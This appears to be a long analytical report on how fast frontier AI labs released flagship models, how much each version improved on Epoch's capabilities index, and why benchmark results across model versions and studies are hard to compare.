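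Keenable also tracked models that took first place on a single benchmark index, and this measure shows the most dramatic change. The average of the last five gaps between new leaders fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 a year later, then rose to 28 by July 2026. First place can change hands more often just because several labs have similar scores, so this figure partly measures how closely matched the labs were.

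### Competition between the labs

The labs have a strong commercial reason to release quickly, because customers can leave. In Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026), several business leaders said that company technology teams were avoiding long commitments to any one model so that they could switch. The teams did switch, and Cawley's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026) reported data from the web-hosting company Vercel showing that most AI traffic there ran on models less than two months old.

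Free models add to the pressure to release new flagships. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), the best open models that could run on a home computer's graphics processor were a year or less behind the best models of any kind. A company that went a year without improving its flagship would therefore be competing with free models that were nearly as good.

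This evidence shows that labs can lose customers by releasing slowly, but not that competition made releases faster in 2025 than in 2024. The same six labs were already competing in 2024. The data on customers switching models come from 2026 and may partly reflect the faster releases, since customers can switch to a new model only after it is released. Competition also didn't speed up Meta, and it can delay a launch, as when Meta held back Behemoth because the model was not good enough. Competition explains why labs wanted to release more often better than how they were able to.

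### Cheaper gains from later training

With reasoning models, the labs gained a new way to improve a model without repeating pre-training, the most expensive stage. They can apply more reinforcement learning to the same underlying model and release the result as a new version.

The best example is DeepSeek's R1, which shares V3's underlying model. It came out 25 days after V3 and scored 6.6 points higher on Epoch AI's index. That gain is larger than the difference between GPT-4 and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months apart.

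The timing is also consistent with reasoning models having raised the pace. Epoch AI found that after the first ones appeared in September 2024, the best score on its index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A lab that waited for a three-point improvement before each release would release a model every 78 days at the faster rate and every 183 days at the slower one.

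Labs do not follow such a simple rule, however. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 even though it scored slightly lower than GPT-5. Most labs also don't disclose which versions share an underlying model, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 20 flagships of 2025 were cheap to make. Still, this explanation is the best supported, because it involves something that changed shortly before the pace rose.

The faster pace may not last. According to Epoch's review, OpenAI and Anthropic indicated in early 2025 that they could keep increasing reinforcement learning at the then-current rate for only one or two years before running short of computing power. The labs' release rate had not fallen by August 2026.

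### Shorter waits before release

Labs may also be releasing models sooner after they finish them. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* says that when ChatGPT launched in late 2022, its underlying technology was nearly a year old. After GPT-4, it argues, labs released models almost as soon as they had trained them, because competitors were rushing to keep up.

But shortening the wait between finishing a model and releasing it can speed up releases only while the wait is shrinking. If a lab finishes a model every 100 days and releases each one 60 days later, its releases are 100 days apart. If it then cuts the wait to 20 days, the next gap is 60 days, but later gaps return to 100. To keep the gaps at 60 days, the lab would have to finish models more often.

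Obsolete gives no training dates for the models of 2024 and 2025, and labs seldom publish them. OpenAI also provides two counterexamples. It released o3 almost four months after announcing it, and in 2026 it made "many changes" to its newest models during talks with the US government before releasing them to the public (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*).

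Altman expects safety work to slow releases more in future. In Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), published the same week as his remarks to CNBC about speeding up, he predicted that OpenAI would be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety". Alignment means making AI systems act as people intend.

Like a shorter wait before release, Google's practice of releasing experimental versions first lets the public use its models sooner without Google building them any faster.

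### AI help with AI research

The remaining explanation is that AI models are helping to build their successors. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in June 2026 that labs with even weak self-improvement should release faster over time, and that this was happening only at Anthropic and OpenAI. SwiftAlerts made its chart to test his claim, but acknowledged that more money, better management or a decision to release more often would produce the same pattern.

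Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported heavy use of AI in their research. Claude could lead less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026, 12% in May, 22% in July and 26% in August, according to company figures quoted by 新智元. At OpenAI, AI agents were working 3.1 times as many days as human researchers by mid-August, counting eight hours as a day.

These figures are evidence that AI-led research did not cause the faster pace in 2025. The gaps between Anthropic's releases had fallen to about eight weeks by that autumn, months before Claude could lead even 1% of the work. AI could still have helped in smaller ways, such as writing code under a researcher's direction, and Krieger credited internal tools with helping Anthropic move fast in 2025. Nobody has published a measurement of how many days such help saved.

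Computing power limits how much extra AI labour can help. Epoch's review, drawing on press reports, found that OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for experiments rather than for training its released models or running them for customers. AI agents can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the lab still needs processors and time to run it.

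## How much each new version improved

A lab that doubles its number of releases may be improving its models twice as fast, or it may be splitting the same improvement into smaller steps. Distinguishing these requires a single scale for models released years apart. The most complete is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which earlier sections used to compare individual models. On this scale, version numbers were a poor guide to how much a model had improved, and more than half of the steps between flagships were too small to measure with confidence.

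### How the index works

Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years. Every model does badly on a test when it is new, and once models get nearly everything right, the test can no longer distinguish the best models from the very good ones. The ECI avoids this problem by combining many tests. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the 59 that Epoch uses to score 264 models.

No model has taken all 59 tests. Epoch therefore uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, each model has one number for its capability (C), and each benchmark has one for its difficulty (D) and one for its slope (α). The formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

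expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model should score 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. The test's slope determines how quickly the score rises as models improve. For example, the puzzle test ARC-AGI and the machine-learning test WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. A model that improves from 145 to 150 on the index should rise from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 49% to 59% on WeirdML.

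Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from test scores alone, without using a model's release date or the computing power behind it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, describes the same basic approach. Google DeepMind funded the paper and some of its researchers worked on it, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, but Epoch runs the index independently.

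The numbers on the scale are arbitrary, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch sets the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to those two. In theory, ten points represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale, but this is true only if the formula describes well how models improve.

To show what a point on the index means in practice, Epoch AI compared the index with the "time horizon" that the research group METR measures. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon.

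A single score can summarise a model's performance fairly well because models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Across 15 tests, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between those in the same field and 0.68 between those in different fields. Some of this correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones, which are better at almost everything.

The index also has the weaknesses of the tests it uses. Developers can train models to do well on particular benchmarks, and a specialised model can score low despite being very good at its speciality. A high score does not guarantee useful work either. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November 2026 trial on real tasks from Epoch's office, in which all six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, fell short of the standard Epoch expects of employees.

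Epoch recalculates every score when it adds new results, so a model's score can change even if nobody has tested it again. On 4 November 2026, Epoch announced a new statistical method. Barry (2026) said in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the method gives better-justified error ranges and allows direct comparisons between models. Unless otherwise noted, the scores in this section come from Epoch's table of 1 September 2026, before that change.

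Revisions to a model's score can be as large as the gain from a new version. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150.0 in September and 152 in a later calculation, reported in Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*. It was the fourth-best model available on its release day by the September scores and the second-best by the later ones.

### Did a bigger number mean a bigger improvement?

The table below lists 20 flagship upgrades, including those where the model kept its name. Each gain is the new model's score minus the old model's in Epoch AI's September table, which also gives a 90% range for each score. If the two models' ranges overlap, some or all of the gain may be measurement error.

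| Step | Days | Gain in points | Do the ranges overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New whole number** | | | |
| Grok 2 to Grok 3 | 188 | 8.3 | no |
| Grok 3 to Grok 4 | 142 | 7.8 | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June) to Gemini 3 Pro | 166 | 7.2 | no |
| Llama 3.1 to Llama 4 Maverick | 256 | 4.1 | yes |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 113 | 2.9 | no |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (September) to Gemini 2.0 Pro | 134 | 2.9 | yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 | 87 | 1.2 | yes |
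| **New decimal** | | | |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro to Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48 | 9.0 | no |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 125 | 7.5 | no |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 96 | 6.4 | yes |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 29 | 3.7 | no |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 108 | 3.5 | no |
| Claude Opus 4.1 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55 | 2.5 | yes |
| Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.1 | 75 | 1.4 | yes |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 97 | −0.4 | yes |
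| **Same name** | | | |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, September 2024 upgrade | 168 | 5.5 | yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 upgrade | 124 | 4.3 | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 upgrade | 30 | 2.8 | yes |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 upgrade | 128 | 2.3 | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May 2025 upgrade | 42 | −1.6 | yes |

The table leaves out steps where either model has no score or the version numbers aren't comparable, such as o1 to GPT-4.5. The exception is o3 to GPT-5, which counts as a new whole number because GPT-5 replaced both of OpenAI's lines. Epoch scored only the December 2024 version of Grok 2, and scored Gemini 1.5 Pro only from May 2024, so the first gains for those two models are less certain.

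Models with a new whole version number gained an average of 4.9 points, those with a new decimal 4.2, and upgrades under the same name 2.7. But the whole-number releases also followed longer waits, averaging 155 days compared with 79 for the decimals. Per 100 days, whole-number releases gained 3.2 points and decimal releases gained 5.3. Without Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest gain in the table, the decimal releases would still have gained 4.2 points per 100 days. The groups are small, but they show no sign that progress was fastest in whole-number releases.

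Anthropic's version numbers were a particularly poor guide to improvement. Its October 2024 upgrade kept the same name but added 4.3 points, and 3.7 Sonnet added another 7.5. Claude Opus 4, which had a new whole number and came from a more expensive tier, scored only 1.2 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, the smallest gain of any Anthropic flagship in these two years.

That small overall gain combines larger changes in both directions. In Epoch AI's tables of individual benchmarks, Opus 4's best score on SimpleBench, a test of common sense, was 59%, compared with 46% for 3.7 Sonnet. Its best score on the programming test Aider Polyglot was also higher, at 72% compared with 65%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best score fell from 80% to 76%. A customer who wanted help with code could reasonably have noticed a bigger improvement than the change in the index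 suggests.

The three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 on the index in March 2025, 143.0 in May and 145.8 in June. Google had presented the May version as better at writing code, and its Aider Polyglot score did rise from 73% to 77%. The GPQA Diamond score fell from 84% to 67% in May and returned to 85% in June, so one odd test result may explain much of the apparent decline in May. The error ranges of the three index scores also overlap, so the index cannot show that the model changed between March and June.

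GPT-5.1 is a similar case. It scored 0.4 points below GPT-5, but its range, from 148.5 to 150.8, includes GPT-5's score of 150, so the difference is too small to measure. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 only 29 days after GPT-5.1 and again raised the version number by 0.1, but this time the gain, 3.7 points, was large enough to measure.

Labs sometimes released a flagship that scored well below the one before it. GPT-4.5 scored 5.0 points lower than o1, because it belonged to a different OpenAI line. The next model, o3, scored 9.4 points higher than GPT-4.5 and 4.4 higher than o1. DeepSeek-V3.1, which is missing from the September table, scored 138.8 in an earlier Epoch AI table, about three points below the updated R1 that it replaced.

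### How much a model can improve in 50 days

The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. If a developer keeps up with that rate and releases a new flagship after 50 days, the new model should score about 1.9 points higher than the old one (14 × 50/365). By Epoch's rough conversion, it could handle tasks about 30% longer.

The table applies the same calculation to actual gaps.

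| Step | Days | Expected gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 29 | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 56 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 | 87 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 97 | 3.7 | −0.4 |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 113 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June) to Gemini 3 Pro | 166 | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick to Muse Spark | 368 | 14.1 | 19.5 |

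The expected gain poorly predicts the improvement from any single release, but it is more accurate over several releases because a disappointing model and a strong successor partly cancel out. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 together added 3.3 points in 126 days, compared with an expected 4.8.

An expected gain of 1.9 points is also about the size of the error on one model's score. The 90% range for GPT-5.2, for example, extends about 1.7 points on either side of its score. If two models had independent errors of that size, the error on the difference between their scores would be 1.7 × √2, or 2.4 points. The best score takes 63 days to rise that much, and Anthropic's last two gaps between releases in 2025 were shorter. Even if each new Claude improved at exactly the same rate as the best score, the gain would often be too small to confirm with the index.

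This calculation is only a guide, because the models took many of the same tests and their errors are therefore not fully independent. The ranges are also wider for models far from the two fixed points. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has a range of about 3.2 points on either side, equal to almost three months of progress among the top models.

Releasing more often did not make a lab improve faster. Between February and November 2025, Anthropic released four successors to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and gained 8.2 points. In almost the same period, Google gained 17.4 points with two newly named models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and two upgrades to 2.5 Pro. Google had more catching up to do, since Gemini 2.0 Pro was 6.2 points behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it finished 3.1 points ahead.

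Meta went more than a year without a new flagship and then gained 19.5 points with its next one, well above the trend. A lab that falls behind can learn from others' published methods and skip intermediate versions, so a long gap between releases may be followed by an unusually large gain.

The rate of 14 points a year may already be out of date, because Epoch calculated it from models released up to June 2026. In November, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, about six points above the trend line. This score comes after the change of method, so some of the difference may not be real progress.

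METR's measurements also point to a faster pace. If the index rises 14 points a year and a five-point rise corresponds to a doubling of the time horizon, the time horizon should double every 4.3 months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that it doubles about every 3.6 months. The two estimates are not independent, because METR's time horizon is one of the tests in the index.

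### How long models stayed in first place

GPT-4 held first place for 352 days. Epoch AI counted 17 more leaders after it, up to June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads was o1's, at 98 days.

Part of the drop from a year to seven weeks comes from counting extra versions of the same model. GPT-5 lost first place after 61 days to GPT-5 Pro, which scored 0.3 points higher. In the same way, o3 lost it to o3-pro by less than half a point. Leaving out small models and "Pro" versions, as this report's counts do, makes some of the leads much longer:

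| Model | Days in first place, all models | Days in first place, flagships only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 352 | 352 |
| o3 | 55 | 113 |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 103 |
| o1 | 98 | 98 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 | 84 |

These figures use Epoch's release dates and the September scores. Counting o1 from its release in ChatGPT, 12 days before Epoch's date, would raise its lead to 110 days.

The second column also depends on tiny differences in score. o3's figure of 113 days is right only if it stayed ahead of Grok 4, which scored 0.15 points lower in September. The two models were tied in Epoch's earlier table, and a slightly higher score for Grok 4 would have cut o3's lead to 84 days.

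Epoch treats any increase in the top score, however small, as a change of leader. It acknowledges that several leads would last longer if a new leader had to win by more than the margin of error. It also judges the leaders in hindsight, using scores it has recalculated since the models were released.

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro changed places between two versions of the table. GPT-5.5 Pro led by 161.3 to 161.0 in the table with data up to June 2026, but Fable 5 led by 162.5 to 161.7 in the September table. GPT-5.5 Pro therefore kept first place when Fable 5 came out according to the June table, but lost it after 47 days according to the September one. Both differences are far smaller than the error ranges, so the two models are best described as tied.

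First place is also a poor measure of how active a lab is. OpenAI made 12 of the 17 models that took first place after GPT-4 in the September table. Anthropic released five flagships in 2025, as many as OpenAI, but none took first place.

### When benchmarks stop measuring progress

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so highly that further improvement hardly shows. Benchmarks tend to reach this point within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. By 2025, o3 scored 93% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and o4-mini scored 99% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

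A saturated test makes progress look slow. According to the ECI formula, a model that improves from 145 to 150 on the index should gain 24 percentage points on ARC-AGI, but the same five-point improvement from 165 to 170 should add only one percentage point, from 98% to 99%.

By 2025, GPQA Diamond was becoming less useful for telling flagship models apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84% in March, Grok 4 scored 87% in July and GPT-5 scored 85% in August. The gap was wider on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, where GPT-5 scored 25%, Grok 4 scored 12% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 11%.

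Faulty questions can also keep the highest possible score on a test below 100%. Epoch later found errors affecting 43% of the problems in the main part of the first version of FrontierMath. It now rescales those scores so that the highest possible score counts as 100%.

Combining tests reduces the problem of saturation but does not remove it. The new version of the index cannot use a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch changes it to 99.9%. Tim H (2026) argued in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results. This is probably because, under the index's formula, a model must be 33 points above ARC-AGI's difficulty to have an expected score of 99.9%, but only 22 points above it for 99%. Perfect scores are most common among the newest models, which are the ones people most want to compare.

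### Was GPT-5 a disappointing step?

Critics of GPT-5 could point to its small improvement over o3, which paying customers already had. GPT-5 scored 2.9 points higher than o3, a smaller gain than o1-preview, o1 or o3 had made over OpenAI's previous best model. Scores rose from 82% to 85% on GPQA Diamond and from 53% to 57% on SimpleBench. Three rival models already available, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored 60% or more on SimpleBench. Customers had reason to expect a larger improvement because OpenAI had last used a new whole number for GPT-4.

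GPT-5 looked better on other tests. It scored 25% on FrontierMath, compared with 10% for o3, and 66% on a test of basic visual physics, compared with 52%. But these gains over o3 do not disprove the complaint that GPT-5 was not clearly ahead of its rivals on everything.

The main defence of GPT-5 is that, as its number suggests, it should be compared with GPT-4. Epoch AI found dramatic gains both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5. It had to use different tests for the two comparisons, because GPT-5's predecessors had already saturated most of the tests on which GPT-3 had achieved a meaningful score.

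That comparison has two weaknesses. Epoch chose well-known benchmarks on which the earlier model had struggled, which left room for a large gain in both cases. It also lacked results for the original GPT-4 on three of the tests and used later versions instead. Epoch's index now scores the June 2023 version, which it used for two of those tests, 4.3 points below the original. The error ranges overlap, so the June version may not have been worse, but the lower score casts doubt on Epoch's reasoning that using later versions would, if anything, understate the improvement.

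METR's time horizon avoids most of these problems because it applies the same measure to all three models. GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's. The second increase was smaller but took less time, so progress by this measure had not slowed. The time horizon doubled every 197 days between GPT-3's publication in May 2020 and GPT-4's release, and every 189 days between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

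GPT-5 scored 23.8 points higher than GPT-4 on the ECI. GPT-4o accounted for 2.6 of those points, o1-preview for 7.0, o1 for 6.9, o3 for 4.4 and GPT-5 for 2.9. More than half of the gain came from o1-preview and o1. The step from o3 to GPT-5 took 13% of the time between GPT-4 and GPT-5 and accounted for 12% of the gain.

The pace had risen to 14 points a year by then, however, so GPT-5 should have gained 4.3 points over o3. It fell short mainly because o3 had been better than expected. At release, o3 was 1.4 points above Epoch's trend line, while GPT-5 was almost exactly on it. This evidence is weaker than it seems, since Epoch used both models to draw the line. Given the error range for o3, the true gain could be anywhere from 1.5 to 4.7 points, which includes the expected 4.3.

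GPT-5 was a modest improvement on o3, as critics said, and OpenAI's choice of version number made it look larger. But the modest improvement was not evidence that progress was ending. In November 2026, 459 days after GPT-5's release, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 24 points higher than GPT-5. The same improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 took 877 days.

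## Why test results from different versions are hard to compare

A model's score on a test depends partly on the settings, the software around the model and the wording of the instructions. If any of these changes between two tests, the difference in scores no longer measures how much the new version improved. Researchers often don't report these details, and by the time they publish, many users have moved to a newer model.

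### When the model behind a name changes

Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 22 September 2026. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* reports that three days later Xiaomi put a different version, designed to repeat itself less, behind the same API identifier. Two researchers who tested "mimo-v2.6-pro" that week could have tested different models without knowing it. If they were studying repetitive writing, their results could have differed because of Xiaomi's change.

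To solve this, a researcher would need to record the time and time zone of the test as well as the date. Xiaomi made the switch at 6 a.m. Chinese time on 25 September, when it was still 24 September in London and New York.

An identifier fixed to one snapshot avoids the problem, while one that moves to newer versions suits customers who want improvements without changing their code. The Chinese company ByteDance offers both kinds, with doubao-seed-2-1-pro-260915 for the snapshot of 15 September 2026 and a separate "evolving" identifier for newer versions.

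Even an identifier that looks fixed can point to a different model if the developer's policy allows it. Google, for example, redirected a dated Gemini 2.5 Pro identifier to later versions. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* also cites Anthropic's report that requests to Claude Fable 5 that triggered its safeguards could go to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. The score on a test with many sensitive questions could therefore have combined answers from two models.

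Many studies don't identify their model precisely enough for readers to check any of this. Only seven of the 40 studies in the *Half-Lives* audit gave a dated snapshot or something equally exact. The others used names such as "ChatGPT" or "Copilot", products that have run on many models. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that 68% of medical research papers that named a model also specified the version, but they applied a looser standard that could accept a date of access. A date identifies the model only if someone has recorded what the developer was running that day.

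### When the settings change the score

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test on which the best models had scored under 1% in March. It scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup. Both results come from ARC Prize, which runs the test, as quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

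Which model looks better also depends on the setup. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, almost nine points ahead of Astra under the same conditions. But Astra's adapted score is 21 points higher than Fable's standard one. The standard setup is the right one for ranking models. The adapted setup is better evidence of what Astra can do with software that suits it, but it doesn't show how Fable would do with the same help.

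Three settings matter for most models. Reasoning effort controls how long the model works on a problem before answering. Tools let it search the web or run code. The scaffold is the software that gives the model its task, carries out the actions it chooses and returns the results. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of published AI evaluations, cites work by METR on tasks that require a series of actions. On some of these tasks, how researchers set up a model affected the results much more than which version they tested.

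Small disadvantages can add up. Gringras and Salahshoor consider a test with nine settings, each of which lets the model reach 95% of its potential. If the losses are independent and multiply, the model reaches 0.95⁹, or 63%, of its potential overall. At 90% for each setting, the figure falls to 39%. The researchers acknowledge that in practice one good setting can partly make up for a poor one.

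Public results rarely show how much a single setting matters. Gringras and Salahshoor tried to estimate this for SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming problems, but four of their comparisons changed the model along with the setting. For example, their estimate for the scaffold compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it includes the improvement between the two models.

Scores from different versions are hard to compare when the tests have changed along with the models. OpenAI reported SWE-bench Verified scores of 33.2% for GPT-4o and 74.9% for GPT-5. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* uses this pair as an example of how quickly results go out of date, but warns that the tests had changed too. GPT-5 was clearly better at programming, but it is unknown how much of the 41.7-point difference came from the model.

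Readers can't correct for settings that researchers leave out. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21% of the full papers they examined on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was switched on. Only 2% of abstracts did, and many people read only the abstract.

### When a better model breaks an existing application

A new version can be better overall and still fail at a job that the old one did perfectly. Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe in *Prompt Migration* how this happened at their company, Tursio, which makes a search program that turns questions in everyday language into database queries.

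Tursio built the program in 2023 on GPT-4-32k, a version of GPT-4 that could handle longer texts. In June 2024 OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would shut that model down, so Tursio moved to GPT-4.5. In April 2025, less than seven weeks after releasing GPT-4.5, OpenAI gave three months' notice for that model too, and Tursio moved to GPT-4.1. Tursio ran its existing tests on all three models, using the prompts it had developed for GPT-4-32k.

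| Model, in the order Tursio used them | Tests passed with the old prompts | Tests passed with rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-32k | 100% | – |
| GPT-4.5 | 97.3% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 100% |

Some failures were misunderstandings. Both newer models took a database column named TIMES_LATE to be about dates. GPT-4.1 left out the sorting step when answering questions about periods such as "last three months". GPT-4.5 sometimes added remarks such as "could not find", which the rest of the program could not process.

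OpenAI had warned customers about one of the causes. It said in its guide to GPT-4.1 that the model followed instructions more closely and guessed less at what people had left unsaid. This helps people who write complete instructions, but Tursio's old prompts relied on the model to fill in the gaps.

Tursio fixed the problem by rewriting the prompts. The old prompt for picking out search conditions had a few short instructions and some examples. The new one specified the exact output format, how to write column names, and what to return if a question contained no conditions. With the new prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test. The company also collected 110 questions from customers' use of the program, at three levels of difficulty, to try on each future model before switching.

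Tursio had adjusted its prompts until GPT-4-32k passed every test, so no other model could have done better. The tests therefore measured how much performance dropped when Tursio switched models, and they do not show that GPT-4-32k was the best of the three. A failure rate of 2% or 3% can be serious for a program like this one, which makes an average of 33 calls to a model per question. If each call had a one-in-a-thousand chance of spoiling the answer, about 3% of answers would be wrong.

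The evidence comes from one company's account of its own product, so other companies may have had an easier or harder time. But companies have to repeat the work with every switch, so one that adopted each new OpenAI flagship in 2025 would have had to check its prompts five times.

Tursio's experience also shows why giving two models identical instructions is not always fair, since the instructions may favour the model they were written for. But if each model gets its own instructions, the two tests are not quite the same.

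### When research comes out too late

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* covers 40 studies published in the year to 17 July 2026, on subjects from medicine to programming. The newest model in each study was a median of 281 days old at publication. The middle half ranged from 75 to 478 days, and the oldest was 939 days.

Journal articles were the slowest, with a median delay of 395 days. The median was 56 days for preprints, which researchers post online before other experts have reviewed them. In 35 of the 40 studies, the developer of at least one tested model had already released a successor. Only three studies clearly repeated any of their tests on a newer model.

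Slow journals only partly explain why studies test old models. One article came out three days after the journal accepted it, and the newest model it tested was already about 287 days old. Three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 tested no model less than 455 days old. We can't tell from the audit how common such cases are, because its author picked the 40 studies for variety and was the only person who classified them.

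Bin Tareaf and colleagues studied 11,628 papers on language models in medicine from January 2023 to June 2026. For about half of them, they could calculate the delay between the release of the newest model named in the paper and the paper's publication. The average delay grew from about four months at the start of the period to 18 months at the end.

The delay was bound to grow somewhat because discontinued models keep getting older. If medical researchers had kept studying the same mix of model families as in 2023, the average delay would have reached almost 33 months. Their move to newer models offset only 56% of that increase.

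Randomised trials, which assign people to treatments by chance, are the strongest type of medical evidence, but they tested the oldest models. The median age of those models was 21 months, compared with three months for models tested in preprints. Only half of the trials specified the version, a smaller share than for any other type of experiment or observational study.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that randomised trials lag behind current models mainly because of which models researchers choose, not because trials take a long time. They found that 62% of randomised trials tested a discontinued model family, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families that were still getting new releases, trials were no further behind than other research.

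This argument has two weaknesses. A trial planned around GPT-3.5 in 2023 and published in 2025 would count as a study of a discontinued family, even though the model was current when the researchers chose it. The paper estimates that trials take one to two years from design to publication, so slow research could produce the same pattern. The paper also groups "ChatGPT" with GPT-3.5, so a trial that used a newer model but called it only "ChatGPT" in its abstract could look more outdated than it was. The comparison among current families avoids both problems but includes just 22 trials.

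Gringras and Salahshoor measured the delay in capability instead of time. They examined 18,574 studies in medicine, law, programming, education and science, and used Epoch's index to compare the models tested with the best one available at the time of the test. The median study was 10.45 points behind. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, that is about nine months of progress.

The true gap may be smaller. Most papers did not include test dates, so the two researchers had to estimate them. Among the 746 papers that included a date and used a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or about three months. The estimated dates may be too late, which would exaggerate the gap. Researchers who report their dates may also take more care to test a good model.

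Part of the gap exists because researchers chose cheaper models, such as GPT-4o mini when GPT-4o was available. This choice matters more when papers generalize beyond the models they tested, and Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A doctor who reads that AI fails at a type of diagnosis can't tell that the study tested a small model with its reasoning switched off.

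### How quickly users switch

Many software developers replace their models long before research on them appears. Vercel runs a gateway that passes requests from its customers' programs to hundreds of models. In November 2026, Cawley reported from Vercel's data that models had a "half-life" of six weeks, which presumably means that a model loses half its traffic in that time.

If the decline continued at the same rate, a model would have 40% of its original traffic left after 56 days, the median age for preprints in the *Half-Lives* audit. It would have about 1% left after 281 days, the median for all 40 studies, and less than 0.2% after 395 days, the median for journal articles.

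New models can also become popular before anyone has time to study them properly. According to the *AI Gateway Production Index* (Vercel, 2026), GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, was among the most used models on Vercel's gateway two weeks after its release.

Vercel's customers probably switch models faster than most users. An earlier edition of Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index*, which drew on seven months of traffic from more than 200,000 teams, found that the heaviest workloads used over 30 models on average. For these teams, trying another model can be as simple as changing an identifier. A hospital that has spent months approving one model will keep it longer, so a study of that model may still describe what its doctors use.

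### Do the old findings still hold?

Relying on old research is a problem only if newer models behave differently. Two studies tested this directly and found that some results held for newer models while others failed completely.

Nakajima and Mizuno studied programs that detect AI-written text. Some journals and conferences use such programs to screen submissions. The researchers had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 abstracts published before ChatGPT existed. They trained detectors on the rewrites and set each one to wrongly flag 1% of human-written abstracts.

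A detector trained on the same version it was tested on caught almost all the rewrites. When Nakajima and Mizuno trained it only on the same company's earlier versions, it still caught more than 85% of the rewrites for 18 of the 20 versions they could test this way. But it caught only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model from 2026, even though the rate for Meta's models just before Muse-Glimmer had been above 99%.

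The more the word choices of two versions differed, the worse a detector trained on one did on the other, and GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer differed most from their predecessors. Version numbers did not predict these failures. Llama 4 and Qwen3 both had new whole version numbers, yet detectors trained on their predecessors caught 99.2% of Llama 4's rewrites and 94.7% of Qwen3's.

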